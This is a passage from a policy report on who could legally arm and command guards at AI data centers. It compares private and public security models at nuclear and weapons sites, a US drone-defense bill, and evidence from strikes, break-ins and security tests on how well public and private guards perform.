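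An AI developer would have trouble copying Starbase. Texas requires at least 201 inhabitants for a small city like it, and a finished data center may employ fewer people than that, most of whom live elsewhere. The company would have to build housing and persuade workers to move in. A state can also take away a company's control of a local government. For decades Disney effectively controlled the special district that governed its Florida resort, but in 2023 the Florida legislature gave the governor the power to appoint the district's board. While Disney controlled it, the district had its own fire department but relied on county deputies for policing.

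### The models compared

| | Nuclear power plants | Energy Department weapons sites | Railroad and company police | Starbase police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the guards? | The plant owner or its security firm | A contractor working for the government | The railroad, the company or a police firm it hires | The city |
| Who grants the power? | The NRC for weapons, the state for the use of force | The Energy Department, under section 161k | A state agency or court | The state of Texas |
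| Where does it apply? | At the plant | At the department's sites, on its shipments and in direct pursuit | On company or client property; for railroads, in every state where they own property | Mainly in the city |
| Which weapons? | Ordinary firearms, or machine guns with NRC approval | Firearms the department approves, including machine guns | Whatever the state or court permits | Ordinary police weapons |
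| When is deadly force allowed? | To defend life, and where state law allows more | To defend life, and to stop theft or sabotage of nuclear weapons or material | Roughly as for other police | As for other Texas police |
| Who can withdraw the power? | The NRC | The Energy Department | The agency or court that granted it | Texas can revoke an officer's license, and the city can close the department |

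Only the Energy Department's guards have a federal rule that lets them shoot to protect a thing rather than a person. They guard government property under a government contract, so the guards with the widest power to kill are also under the closest government control. A company can more easily get narrower powers, such as machine guns for guards at a nuclear plant it owns or the power of arrest for its guards in Virginia, but neither option gives guards both machine guns and a general power of arrest.

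### The drone bill

The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* would create another way for companies to get this authority. They would not need a reactor license or a police commission, but their guards could use force only against drones. Current law reserves the use of force against drones for federal agencies and trained state and local officers.

Companies are unsure which methods of detecting drones are legal. Crenshaw and Roberti warned that a federal rule issued in July 2026 could discourage private owners from using sensors that pick up a drone's radio signals, because the rule does not list such sensors among the technologies that need no special authority. The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed letting site owners apply for flight restrictions if they can receive the identification signal that lawful drones broadcast, but an attacker is unlikely to broadcast one.

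The Secretary of Homeland Security would designate the sites after consulting the Secretary of Energy. The only criterion in the Senate text is that a site must be "high-risk", and the text does not describe how a company would apply or how neighbors could object. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Protect Critical Infrastructure from Drones* (2026), a summary from Senator Tom Cotton's office, mentions power plants, nuclear sites, airports, pipelines and dams, but not data centers.

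Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI data centers could qualify because they use a lot of electricity and are important to the economy or national security. One official could therefore extend the power to AI companies without Congress voting on whether they should have it.

The Department of Homeland Security, working with other departments, would have to create the certification program within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The program would set legal, operational and technical standards and require companies to coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration. The department would also report to Congress on how companies used the power and name the people who applied for certification and those who received it.

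A certified guard could act only when necessary to stop a "credible threat" to the safety or security of the site. Existing law uses the same phrase for federal agencies and lets the Secretary of Homeland Security or the attorney general define it. The new passage for companies omits that clause. The department would still have to write regulations, which could define the phrase, but the bill does not require a definition.

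A drone carrying a package toward a cooling plant is an easy case, but the gap could matter when a journalist's or protester's drone films a data center from above. That drone poses no danger to the machines, but a security manager might call it a threat to "security" because film of the fences and doors would help an intruder. The guard would have seconds to decide, and the guard's employer may dislike the film for other reasons.

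Representative Matt Van Epps, who introduced the House bill, told the same outlet that the weapons options include jamming, taking control of the drone by sending it false signals, nets, guns and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. He said the department would decide which ones companies could use. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy was more concerned about automation, since some of these systems can identify and attack a drone without a human decision. The bill doesn't forbid this or require a person to approve each shot.

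CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* reported that utilities and other infrastructure operators generally support wider powers to stop drones, while civil liberties groups and some aviation interests warn about privacy. As evidence of the threat, CBS described a drone that crashed near a Pennsylvania substation in 2020. According to a joint intelligence bulletin, someone appeared to have modified it so it could cause a short circuit.

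Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, asked in May 2026 how the country would protect data centers worth $50 billion or more, and worried about a domestic terrorist with a $3,000 drone. A BlackRock-backed group had agreed in 2025 to buy the data center company Aligned Data Centers. Randolph objected that a handful of corporations own the largest AI data centers, so the bill's grants would have taxpayers subsidize the defense of some of the richest companies in technology.

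Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. Cotton introduced the Senate version on April 22, 2026, and PolicySoup's *S. 4380 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, still listed it as in committee in August. The House version went to three committees on June 9, according to the U.S. Congress. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress first passes one of them or includes its text in another law.

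If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the department took its full 180 days, companies would have a little over four years to use the power before it expired in September 2031. The expiry would make Congress reconsider the power, but by then companies would have bought equipment and trained staff, giving them a reason to lobby for renewal.

### What an AI developer could borrow

A law for AI sites could copy much of the drone bill. An agency could designate a few high-risk sites, certify each guard, approve the weapons, limit their use to the site and set an expiry date. None of this requires the government to license AI. The law could also adopt North Carolina's insurance requirement and section 161k's limit on pursuit.

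Much of what makes the nuclear model strict would be harder to copy because it depends on licensing. No federal agency licenses AI data centers, so none has approved their security plans, set a design basis threat for them or sent inspectors to test their guards. The NRC also recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and AI has no equivalent. The draft SL5 standard contains some similar requirements, but it is voluntary and lets companies certify their own sites.

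Congress could partly fill the gap by licensing the armed force rather than the AI. A company would apply for a permit, accept and pay for inspections and mock attacks, and lose the permit if it broke the rules. Losing the permit would be a weaker sanction than losing an NRC license, because the company could go back to ordinary guards and stay in business, while a nuclear plant that loses its license has to shut down. The drone bill does not say when the department should withdraw a certification or a designation.

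The permit would also have to go to the right company. A reactor license names the firms responsible for the plant. The drone bill would give its powers to the "owner or operator" of a site, or to their security staff and contractors, so a developer that rents its computing power might have no say over the armed guards who protect its weights.

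## How can a public force guard a privately owned site?

The drone bill would give company staff a power that now belongs to public officers. With a public protective force, the government keeps such powers, while the company lets the officers onto its site and often pays for them. Britain and France guard nuclear plants this way, and several American states tried it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. No government appears to have announced such a force for an AI developer.

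### Britain's nuclear police

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary is a police force that specializes in guarding nuclear sites. Parliament created it through the Energy Act 2004, and it began work in April 2005. Its officers are sworn police under a chief constable. A public body, the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, oversees the force and answers to the energy secretary. In March 2026 the force employed more than 1,800 officers and staff at 13 sites, according to the authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026).

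Officers of the UK's Civil Nuclear Constabulary have ordinary police powers inside nuclear sites, within five kilometers of them, and wherever they need to protect nuclear material in transit. They may also pursue a suspect outside these areas. They can stop and question people, and search them or their vehicles under specific laws, as the UK government's *Use of stop and search by the Civil Nuclear Constabulary* explains. The five-kilometer zone is useful because an attacker is likely to study the fence from a public road, where a company guard has no special authority.

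The officers have no special right to kill to protect a site. British police may use reasonable force to prevent a crime or make an arrest, and human rights law permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary. An officer who shot an unarmed person for stealing a disk drive would struggle to meet that test.

The force cost £178.7 million in 2025/26, just under £100,000 per employee, and the companies that run the sites pay most of this. Salisbury CND's *Armed Police* (2025) reposts figures from Parliament for 2024/25, when nuclear energy companies paid £57.9 million, waste and decommissioning sites £80.4 million, and other nuclear sites £6.0 million. Most of the waste and decommissioning sites, including Sellafield, are state-owned, so taxpayers probably bear about half of the charges. The working power stations belong mainly to EDF, the French state's electricity company, so it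 pays for armed British officers it cannot command.

A site company has some say over how many officers it gets. The force agrees its policing requirements with the companies and lists the pressure on their budgets among its financial risks. The company must also describe its security arrangements, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, judges whether they are adequate, as set out in ONR's guide for inspectors, *Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) Response Force*. A company that wanted fewer officers would therefore have to satisfy the regulator. Once an attack begins, the police commander decides what to do.

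After Parliament changed the law in 2023, the force expanded beyond nuclear sites. In April 2025 it took over armed protection of four gas sites, and more than 100 officers transferred from the Ministry of Defence Police to do the work. Its mission there is narrower than at nuclear sites, where officers must defend the material and retake it if attackers seize it. At the gas sites, officers patrol, look for people planning an attack, and support the local police response. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary (2026) also plans to protect British-flagged ferries crossing the English Channel.

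The same change in the law could cover AI. Section 55A of the Energy Act allows the force to protect places, people or materials for "any person" if the energy secretary consents. The secretary must be satisfied that the work is in the interests of national security and does not weaken protection of the nuclear sites. A British data center could therefore get armed police without new legislation, though no AI developer appears to have asked for them.

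### French gendarmes at EDF's reactors

EDF runs all of France's nuclear power plants, and each has a platoon of gendarmes, members of the military force that polices most of rural France. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, there were 18 platoons of 38 gendarmes, 684 in all, with more planned. The gendarmerie creates and commands the platoons. Its headquarters issued the order creating the one at Saint-Laurent-Nouan, published in the Bulletin officiel des armées as *Arrêté portant création du peloton spécialisé de protection de la gendarmerie* (2010).

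EDF's security staff and outside contractors handle reception, surveillance and routine guarding, and the platoon responds to break-ins. If the situation gets worse, local or national gendarmerie units join in, and the prefect, who represents the national government in the area, takes charge. The energy minister set out this division in 2015 in reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 62428*. The minister also described the platoons as service providers working on EDF's behalf, under a funding agreement between the company and the gendarmerie. EDF reportedly pays about €100 million a year.

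The gendarmes train inside all the plant's buildings to get to know them well. French law lets them fire, after two spoken warnings, if they cannot otherwise defend the place they occupy, but only when firing is absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. On paper, this is closer to a right to defend a site than the British rule, although the requirement of absolute necessity would rarely allow them to shoot someone who threatens only equipment.

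The platoons depend on EDF's alarms. In July 2013, 29 Greenpeace activists got into the Tricastin plant in southern France. In his August 2014 question to the minister, the member of parliament Gérald Darmanin credited the gendarmes with keeping the activists from the reactor but complained that EDF's alarms were imprecise or even late. The minister replied that a protester and a terrorist cannot call for the same response, and that the government wanted stronger deterrence to make it easier to tell the two apart. It also wanted to detect intruders earlier and slow them down more, and the platoons were due to receive stun weapons. Data centers attract protesters too, and a force with only lethal weapons would be badly suited to dealing with most intruders.

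In 2015, the only penalty the ministry could impose on EDF for failing to meet its security duties was to withdraw its permission to hold or use nuclear material, which was far too severe for ordinary lapses. The minister was considering graduated penalties. An AI law would also need smaller penalties, because a public force can do little if the company neglects its cameras.

An important difference between the French case and AI is that the French state owns EDF, so a quarrel between EDF and the gendarmerie is a quarrel within the state. A private AI developer would have more reason to resist a public force and more to hide from it.

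### American soldiers after September 11

American nuclear plants already had armed private guards in 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told governors that state forces might also be needed but left the decision to them. That December, the commission's chairman, Meserve (2001), wrote to senators that about 12 of the 63 operating plant sites had National Guard troops and that he knew of no company that had refused the troops.

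In October 2001, New Jersey's acting governor, Donald DiFrancesco, sent State Police and National Guard members to the Oyster Creek, Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants, a deployment that lasted more than seven years. They patrolled outside, while company guards remained responsible for the inside. By the end, the detail numbered 52, according to *New Jersey withdraws National Guard, State Police from nuclear plants* (2008), a repost of a press report. Even if all 52 worked only there, only about ten could be on duty at a time across the three plants.

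State taxpayers at first paid for the public guards. In July 2006, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the assessment of certain fees against operators* required the state treasurer to bill each operator every year for its share of the guards' salaries, equipment and training, up to the actual cost. From the 2008 fiscal year, an operator could avoid the bill if the attorney general found that it had an approved, privately funded security program. This gave companies a financial reason to replace public guards with private ones.

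In June 2007, state officials recommended withdrawing the detail if the operators provided substitutes. The operators agreed to add private patrols outside the plants and to install thermal cameras whose feeds State Police could view at any time. The detail left in December 2008 (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, *New Security Systems in Place at Oyster Creek, Salem and Hope Creek*, 2008).

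Other states were less orderly, and their decisions suggest that a company that does not command a public force may also be unable to keep it. When New York withdrew its troops from the Indian Point plant in 2008, the governor's office cited a wider review of how to use the National Guard. Entergy, which operated the plant, said the troops had never been part of its mandatory security, according to News 12's *National Guard to be removed from Indian Point* (2008). Entergy told ABC7 New York that nobody had notified it of another change there.

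The rules on force could also be secret. Grabowski's *State official seeks loaded weapons for soldiers guarding nuclear power plants* describes a dispute in Pennsylvania over reports that soldiers could carry ammunition only in clips on their belts. The state House of Representatives urged the governor to let them load their weapons. The governor's office refused to confirm or deny the reports and said discussing them put soldiers at risk. If the reports were true, the soldiers were there mainly to be seen. GlobeSt's *Pataki Calls for National Guard Troops at State's Nuclear Plants* (2001) reports that New York's governor, George Pataki, had openly given "added peace of mind" as one reason for sending troops.

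Congress also considered a permanent public force for nuclear plants. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Senate Hearing 107-999* (2003) is the record of a June 2002 hearing on two bills. One would have made nuclear guards a federal force, and the other would have authorized plant companies' employees to carry firearms. In 2005 Congress kept the guards private and gave them access to heavier weapons.

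| | Britain | France | New Jersey, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands? | A chief constable, under a public authority | Gendarmerie officers, then the prefect if an attack escalates | The governor, through the State Police and National Guard |
| Who pays? | Mostly the site companies | EDF, under an agreement with the gendarmerie | Taxpayers, then the operators under the 2006 law |
| Do they enter the site? | Yes, and the companies house them there | Yes, and they train in the buildings | They patrolled outside |
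| When may they use deadly force? | When absolutely necessary | When absolutely necessary, including to defend the place they hold | Under state rules for police and soldiers |
| What if the company disagrees? | The regulator judges the security plan, and the police commander decides how to respond | Gendarmes or the prefect decide how to respond | The governor decides whether the troops stay |

The American deployments are the weakest model for AI. Federal rules already required nuclear plants to defeat a defined group of attackers without outside help, so the soldiers were additional protection. AI data centers have no such requirement, so a public force would be their main armed defense and would need the numbers, training and permanence of the British or French forces.

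### Which agency would guard an AI data center?

The United States has no equivalent of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary. The Federal Protective Service, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects property that the federal government owns, occupies or secures. The Energy Department's federal agents who escort nuclear weapons by road are probably the closest match. Either agency would need a new law to regularly guard privately owned data centers.

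A governor could act sooner by using state police or the National Guard, but each state would set its own standards, and a developer with sites in five states would deal with five commanders. The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it, but the act does not cover National Guard members under a governor's command.

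The simplest sites for a public force to guard are those on government land, such as the Energy Department sites and Air Force bases that may host private data centers. Providing a public armed response there would mostly mean extending an existing service.

### Do the guards need to enter the computing halls?

New Jersey's soldiers stayed outside, while French gendarmes practice in every building. An AI data center probably needs an arrangement between the two, with armed officers kept out of the halls in normal times. They have no daily work among the machines, and each extra person with a pass is another person a foreign intelligence agency could recruit. Keeping them out would also ease fears that the government might use them against the company.

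But responders who have never seen the halls would lose time in an attack. The aisles look alike, the electrical equipment is dangerous, and some fire suppression systems release gas that displaces oxygen. Officers could practice before the company installs the machines, or in a similar hall elsewhere. They could keep emergency keys in a sealed box that sets off an alarm when opened. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorized people in the most protected areas, so the company would need an exception for emergencies and a search afterward for anything an intruder had left behind.

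### Rented data centers

Each British nuclear site has a licensed company that is responsible for its security. A rented AI data center may instead involve a landlord, a cloud company that owns the chips, a developer whose weights run on them, and other customers with no connection to the developer. In an attack, the police commander needs one person who can open doors and cut the power. The natural choice is someone from the company that runs the building. But the developer may be the only one who knows which machines hold the weights and whether they have been fully erased.

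A law or agreement could name one responsible operator for each site and require that operator's leases to bind the tenants. Under its lease, the developer would have to keep someone on call with authority to erase the weights. The leases would also have to specify who bears the loss if the commander evacuates the building or cuts the power, because either would stop other customers' work.

Sharing the cost raises a similar problem. New Jersey's law billed operators according to what the state spent at each plant. Suppose ten armed posts cost $7.7 million a year at a building where one AI developer uses 60 percent of the power. Dividing the bill by electricity use would charge the other tenants about $3.1 million for protection they may not want. If the armed force is there because of one customer, that customer should pay for it.

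### How long would it take?

Soldiers can arrive fastest. Governor Pataki ordered the National Guard to New York's nuclear plants about a month after September 11. A specialist force takes much longer to set up. In Britain, 17 months passed between the 2023 law and the start of work at the four gas sites, and the force then needed part of the following year to reach full strength there, even with experienced officers transferring in. France began deploying its nuclear platoons in March 2007, and the minister reported the deployment complete in April 2015.

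Failures in training also slow recruitment. Just over 80 percent of the Constabulary's recruits passed their initial course in 2025/26. At that rate, a site that needs 51 responders would have to start with about 64 recruits, and more to allow for people who fail vetting or resign. Thirty AI sites would need about 1,500 responders, which is not far short of the total staff the Constabulary has after twenty years.

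A new American force for a handful of sites would probably take two or three years to set up after Congress passed a law. A developer might move its most valuable work to a newer data center in that time, so the agency would have to recruit officers willing to move. British officers moved when one plant at Hinkley Point no longer needed them and another did.

### Who should pay?

The richest technology companies can afford their own guards, which is a strong objection to protecting them with a public force at taxpayers' expense. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State by State Security Update* (2001) records that in 2001 Florida's governor, Jeb Bush, took $6.3 million meant for state employees' raises and spent it on National Guard troops at seaports. When Pennsylvania's governor ended round-the-clock guard duty at nuclear plants, critics said he did it to save money, according to OODA Loop's *Pa.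 Pulls 24-Hour Guard from Nuclear Power Plants*. A force that depends on a state's annual budget may be withdrawn when money is short, regardless of the threat.

Charging the company solves that problem but can give it influence over the force. France's force works under an agreement with EDF, and Britain's refers to the companies it protects as customers. New Jersey's method would suit AI developers better. The treasurer calculated the bill and the operator had to pay it, so the police did not have to negotiate with the company they were guarding. An AI version should probably drop the exemption for companies with private security programs, which would push developers back toward private forces.

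Companies would have less control over the cost than if they hired the guards themselves. The Constabulary's spending rose 16 percent in 2025/26, partly because it took on the gas sites and partly because of national police pay awards and higher employer contributions.

Taxpayers have a stronger reason to share the cost when the public depends on a site. For extra police at gas facilities in England and Wales, a minister must consider them necessary because of a risk to the gas supply, and must expect that losing the supply would have a serious impact on the country, according to the 2008 law reproduced in Better Regulation's *Costs of policing at gas facilities*. An AI data center that runs hospital or payment systems might pass a similar test, while one that serves chatbots and has spare capacity elsewhere would not. Even for gas facilities, the law lets the government recover the cost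 from the industry.

### Few sites and few police

Perhaps only a handful of AI sites would justify an armed force, which would make it hard to sustain an agency that needs training ranges, instructors and a career path. Britain faced the same problem when old reactors closed. The UK government's *Energy Security Bill factsheet* argued that work beyond nuclear sites would let the Civil Nuclear Constabulary keep its specialists until new plants opened, and save the nuclear industry money. But an agency that needs to keep its officers busy has a reason to look for new places to guard. It would be safer to attach the AI unit to an existing force and list the eligible sites in the law.

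The shortage of police in rural areas is a reason to create a dedicated force, but it also makes one harder to create. ANZPAA, a police advisory agency for Australia and New Zealand, warned in 2026 that developers favor rural and remote land, where there are the fewest police, and that protests there could overwhelm them. It suggested moving existing officers. That would help the data center but leave another community with fewer officers, and a sheriff with six deputies could not spare any. New recruits paid for by the company would avoid this problem, and could help with nearby emergencies as long as enough of them stayed on site.

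ANZPAA judged that the police could not, at any reasonable cost, protect councillors, planning officials and technology workers who face threats away from the data center, where they live and work. It recommended giving local officials a police contact instead.

### Secrets between the company and the state

A commander cannot plan to defend the weights without knowing which hall holds them, but the company may not want the government to know. The government may also have intelligence about an attack that it cannot share with the company. A false alarm at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania showed how badly things can go when information is not shared.

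On October 17, 2001, federal officials received a threat against the plant that involved aircraft. The regulator called the operator at about 6:20 p.m. and the state emergency agency at about 7:30. Fighter aircraft patrolled the area, and officials closed the nearby airport. The plant's emergency plan had no category for a "credible threat", so nobody activated the procedure for alerting local officials, and many of them learned of the threat only afterward. By the next day the authorities had decided the threat was not credible. Gekas (2002), a Pennsylvania congressman who held a hearing on the episode, found gaps in communication at several levels.

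Pennsylvania later asked the regulator to share its reviews of plant security and any recommendation on whether to keep the National Guard in place. The governor was sending soldiers to support private guards without access to the federal assessment of how good those guards were.

At an AI site, the company and the public force could each name a few people with security clearances to share floor plans, alarm data and threat warnings. Their agreement could define what counts as a credible threat and set a deadline for passing on a warning. It could also limit what officers may report to other parts of the government. Without such a limit, a developer might fear that officers would report everything they saw, and so tell them too little to do their job.

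## Do public or private forces guard better?

Nobody has compared public and private armed guards defending the same kind of site against the same kind of attacker. The evidence comes from a long argument inside the U.S. Energy Department, some well-documented failures, and tests in which government agents tried to get past guards. It suggests that training, testing and supervision matter more than who employs the guards, although the employer does affect some things, such as whether guards can strike.

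### The Energy Department's two forces

The Energy Department uses both kinds of guard for the same plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Contractors' employees, who have special powers to arrest and shoot, protect the material at its sites, and the department's own federal agents escort it on the road. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two groups in *Nuclear Security* (2010). It counted 2,339 unionized contract officers at six sites and 363 federal agents as of September 2008.

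| | Contract officers at the sites | Federal convoy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 9 to 16 weeks, depending on the site | 21 weeks |
| Later training | Annual refreshers and exercises, which varied by site | About a third of their time |
| Fitness standard | A lower standard for some armed posts | The higher standard throughout their careers |
| Hourly base pay | Top rates of $22.64 to $26.11 for armed officers | $19.54 to $30.90 |
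| Retirement | Mostly savings plans for new hires | A pension at 50 after 20 years |
| May they strike? | Yes, when their labor agreement expires | No |

The federal convoy agents had more training and a better pension than the contract officers who guarded the sites. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2007), a watchdog group, wanted the site guards to become federal employees too, and argued that using federal agents for the convoys had "apparently worked well". But convoy officials told GAO that they had never encountered an attempt to steal material from a shipment, so the agents' record is little evidence of how well they would fight. Inspectors had at least tested the contract officers, who performed effectively in most cases, although one site was rated "needs improvement" in 2008.

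The department considered making the site guards federal employees several times, often because of a strike or the threat of one. A 1992 review found no clear evidence that the change would save much money or improve security. A 1997 report identified aging guards and overtime costs as problems but recommended other remedies. In 2004 a working group recommended federal guards because it wanted a force with the status and skills of an elite military unit. In January 2009 the department rejected the idea as expensive and unlikely to add much security. The department's security chief told a Senate subcommittee that the 2004 group had offered no cost-benefit analysis and no plan for making the change (Podonsky 2010).

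GAO found neither option clearly better. Contractors could probably hire and fire faster, while federal guards could move between sites more easily and could not legally strike. GAO warned that either side could exaggerate the difference by comparing the best version of one system with the worst version of the other. For example, contract guards could also have early pensions and common equipment if the department paid for them.

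Several objections were about the switch itself. Existing guards would have had to compete for their own jobs, with priority going to military veterans, and most guards would have faced lower maximum pay. An AI site with no armed force yet would avoid these problems. They would come up later if a government let a company build its own force and then wanted to replace it, so the first choice could be hard to reverse.

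### When guards stop working

In the spring of 2007, guards at the Pantex weapons plant went on strike for 44 days. The Department of Energy had begun to require fitness and combat skills closer to those of soldiers. Pantex at first applied the higher standard to every post, which could have disqualified many guards. The department was also trying to limit its pension costs, so guards faced a harder job and a less secure retirement.

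During the Pantex strike, POGO (2007) wrote to the energy secretary that about 200 replacements were doing the work of 537 guards. The replacements, who were supervisors from other weapons sites and some of the federal convoy agents, worked six 12-hour days a week after only one week of training on Pantex's weapons and plans. The contractor could not supervise the federal agents, so unarmed federal office staff did. Inspectors could not run a mock attack because there were too few guards to protect the plant during the test. The strike also weakened the Y-12 site, which sent supervisors to help, and those who stayed worked more than 80 hours a week.

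POGO was campaigning for change and relied partly on unnamed sources, but the government's own inspectors were also worried. Podonsky testified that he was confident the material was safe in the first 10 to 12 days but "very concerned" about the time after that. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs most of the weapons sites, later maintained that the agency could manage strikes with replacements. Nobody attacked Pantex during the strike, so neither view was really tested.

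Public employees can also stop turning up. Federal law bars them from striking, but air traffic controllers struck in 1981, and more than 11,000 lost their jobs. A more common problem is that their pay can stop when Congress does not pass a budget. Passenger Terminal Today reported that a government shutdown caused staff shortages at airports across the country. In March 2026, CNN found that 20 airports without federal screeners did not have the long lines seen at some airports that used them (Turtz, 2026, *SPP and TSA-operated US airport security wait times*).

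Either kind of force at an AI site would need a reserve that already knew the building. In 1998 the Energy Department discussed a backup force with a Marine unit trained to protect nuclear weapons, but POGO found that the department never followed through. A law could also let a public force spend fees from AI companies during a government shutdown.

### Three protesters at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the building that stores most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and hammered on its wall. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that the first guard arrived 20 minutes after the break-in. The saboteurs in the earlier example of a rural data center needed only 12 minutes after the alarm.

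Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes failures at almost every stage:

- A fixed camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months.
- An officer used another camera, which showed the activists, but did not notice them.
- A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
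- Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive took a phone call in the patrol car and noticed the activists only when they came over to surrender. The officer then failed to draw a weapon or secure the area.

The guards were private employees, but government decisions contributed to the failure. NNSA had hired one company to run the site, including its cameras and alarms, and another to supply the guards. When guards started a shift, nobody told them which equipment was broken. Federal officials received a daily list of faults but believed a new oversight system did not allow them to make the contractor fix them. That system relied heavily on contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA had rated Y-12 highly on that basis. The department's review found that weak oversight had "essentially blinded" NNSA's senior managers to the problems, according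 to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023).

Money mattered too. In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. The guard contractor then reduced its patrols and announced plans to cut 70 jobs, but it canceled the job cuts after the break-in. NNSA had also dropped an extra barrier while the uranium building was under construction, and some officials said it did so to save money.

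The contractor fired Kirk Garland, the first officer to arrive, who had 30 years' experience. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* objected that he was the only person held to account at that point. The government later dismissed the guard contractor, and NNSA put the guards under the company that ran the site. Workers repaired the cameras and added barriers. GAO found in 2014 that NNSA headquarters had started and then abandoned a security inspection program and had reorganized its security office twice. Some NNSA officials called the period "chaotic" or "dysfunctional".

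If the company at an AI data center maintained the cameras and a public force answered the alarms, responsibility could be divided as it was at Y-12. French gendarmes had the same problem with EDF's alarms at Tricastin. The commander of a public force would need a current list of broken equipment and a way to make the company repair it.

### Failures by public forces

On September 19, 2014, a man with a folding knife climbed the White House fence, ran across the lawn and entered through an unlocked front door. He pushed past a Secret Service officer and got as far as the East Room before officers tackled him. The Secret Service officers who guard the White House are federal employees, so public forces can fail even at one of the country's best-known buildings.

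The Secret Service officers made mistakes similar to those at Y-12. A government review found that the officer with the attack dog was in his van on a personal phone call, without his radio earpiece. Some officers could not hear radio messages clearly, and others assumed that thick bushes would stop the intruder. An independent panel later calculated that the uniformed officers had received about 25 minutes of training each, on average, in 2013. The director of the Secret Service resigned within two weeks of the break-in.

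Police can also arrive in time and still fail to stop an attacker. In 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The first officers arrived within minutes, and nearly 400 came from local, state and federal agencies, but more than an hour passed before some of them confronted him. They had no clear commander and treated him as barricaded in a room, although children were still inside with him. A public force assigned to one data center should do better, because it would have one commander and a plan for the building.

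### Mock attacks

Armed attacks on guarded sites are so rare that mock attacks provide much of the evidence about guards' skill. Since 2005 federal law has required the NRC to test each commercial nuclear plant this way at least every three years. A team with laser-equipped weapons tries to reach equipment whose loss would damage the reactor's fuel, and the plant's private guards try to stop it. In the 1990s, under an earlier version of the program, the mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested.

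Results improved after the plants added guards and barriers following September 11. But the NRC's public summaries omit the names of plants that fail, and plants know the date in advance because they need extra guards to protect the real reactor during the exercise. In 2004 the nuclear industry chose Wackenhut, a security firm that guarded almost half the plants, to supply the mock attackers, so the firm could end up testing its own employees. Such conflicts could become more common from 2028, when the plants' owners start leading the exercises instead of the NRC.

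Guards at Energy Department sites sometimes knew details of security tests in advance. Before a mock attack at Y-12 in June 2003, two guards saw computer simulations of all four scenarios. According to POGO, guards also told investigators that in earlier years they had learned which building and wall the attackers would choose. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that even after the 2012 break-in, an inspector at Y-12 found a copy of a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before officers were due to take it.

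Other weaknesses involved practice and equipment. At another group of Energy Department sites, GAO found that the department did not require each officer to take part in mock attacks or require sites to record who had. Of the 105 officers GAO interviewed there, 66 reported unreliable radios.

Troops fail these exercises too, even though they answer to military commanders and cannot go on strike. In 2013 Air Force troops at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana took too long to regain control of a nuclear missile silo in an exercise that simulated its capture.

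### Covert tests of guards and screeners

The Federal Protective Service oversees about 13,000 contract guards who check visitors to federal buildings. In early 2024, GAO investigators tried to bring a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife, hidden in a bag, into 14 buildings. The guards detected the item in 14 of 27 attempts, according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), and the Protective Service's own tests gave similar results. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could easily be between a third and two-thirds.

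The guards had performed poorly for years. In an earlier review, reported by Security Magazine, GAO found that some guards failed in more than half of the agency's recent tests and that none of the contractors it examined had met the requirements for training or certifying guards. The companies employed the guards, but the government wrote the requirements and was supposed to enforce them.

GAO recommended in 2025 that the agency use its test results to improve performance. The agency had also spent years developing a computer system to check that guards were qualified and posts were staffed, but it did not work well enough to replace paper records. The House then voted 402–0 for a bill that would make the agency analyze its tests and require contractors to retrain guards who failed (Government Executive, 2025).

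Federal employees did even worse in one set of airport tests. In 2015 the press reported that undercover Department of Homeland Security agents had taken fake explosives or banned weapons past federal screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. This does not show that the contract guards were better, because the airport testers knew the screening procedures and were trying to beat them, while GAO's investigators used ordinary objects in a bag.

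A few American airports use private screeners, which allows a much closer comparison between public and private screening. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires that these screeners follow the same procedures, meet the same hiring and training standards, and get at least the same pay and benefits as federal screeners. GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) compared 16 of these airports with national averages and averages for airports of similar size, using 2009 to 2011 data.

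| Measure | What it tests | Result at the private airports |
|---|---|---|
| False images of weapons and bombs on X-ray screens | Whether screeners spot the threat | Better than similar airports about half the time |
| Annual recertification | Whether screeners pass skill tests at the first attempt | Better than similar airports in most cases |
| Unannounced observation | How screeners instruct and treat passengers | Most of the airports tested scored below similar airports |
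| Covert tests | Whether screeners follow procedures when someone carries a test item | Homeland Security withheld the details |

GAO could not attribute the differences to the employer because checkpoint layouts, airline schedules and types of passenger also varied. Still, the comparison is the best available evidence on the effect of the employer alone, and it shows no consistent advantage for public or private screeners.

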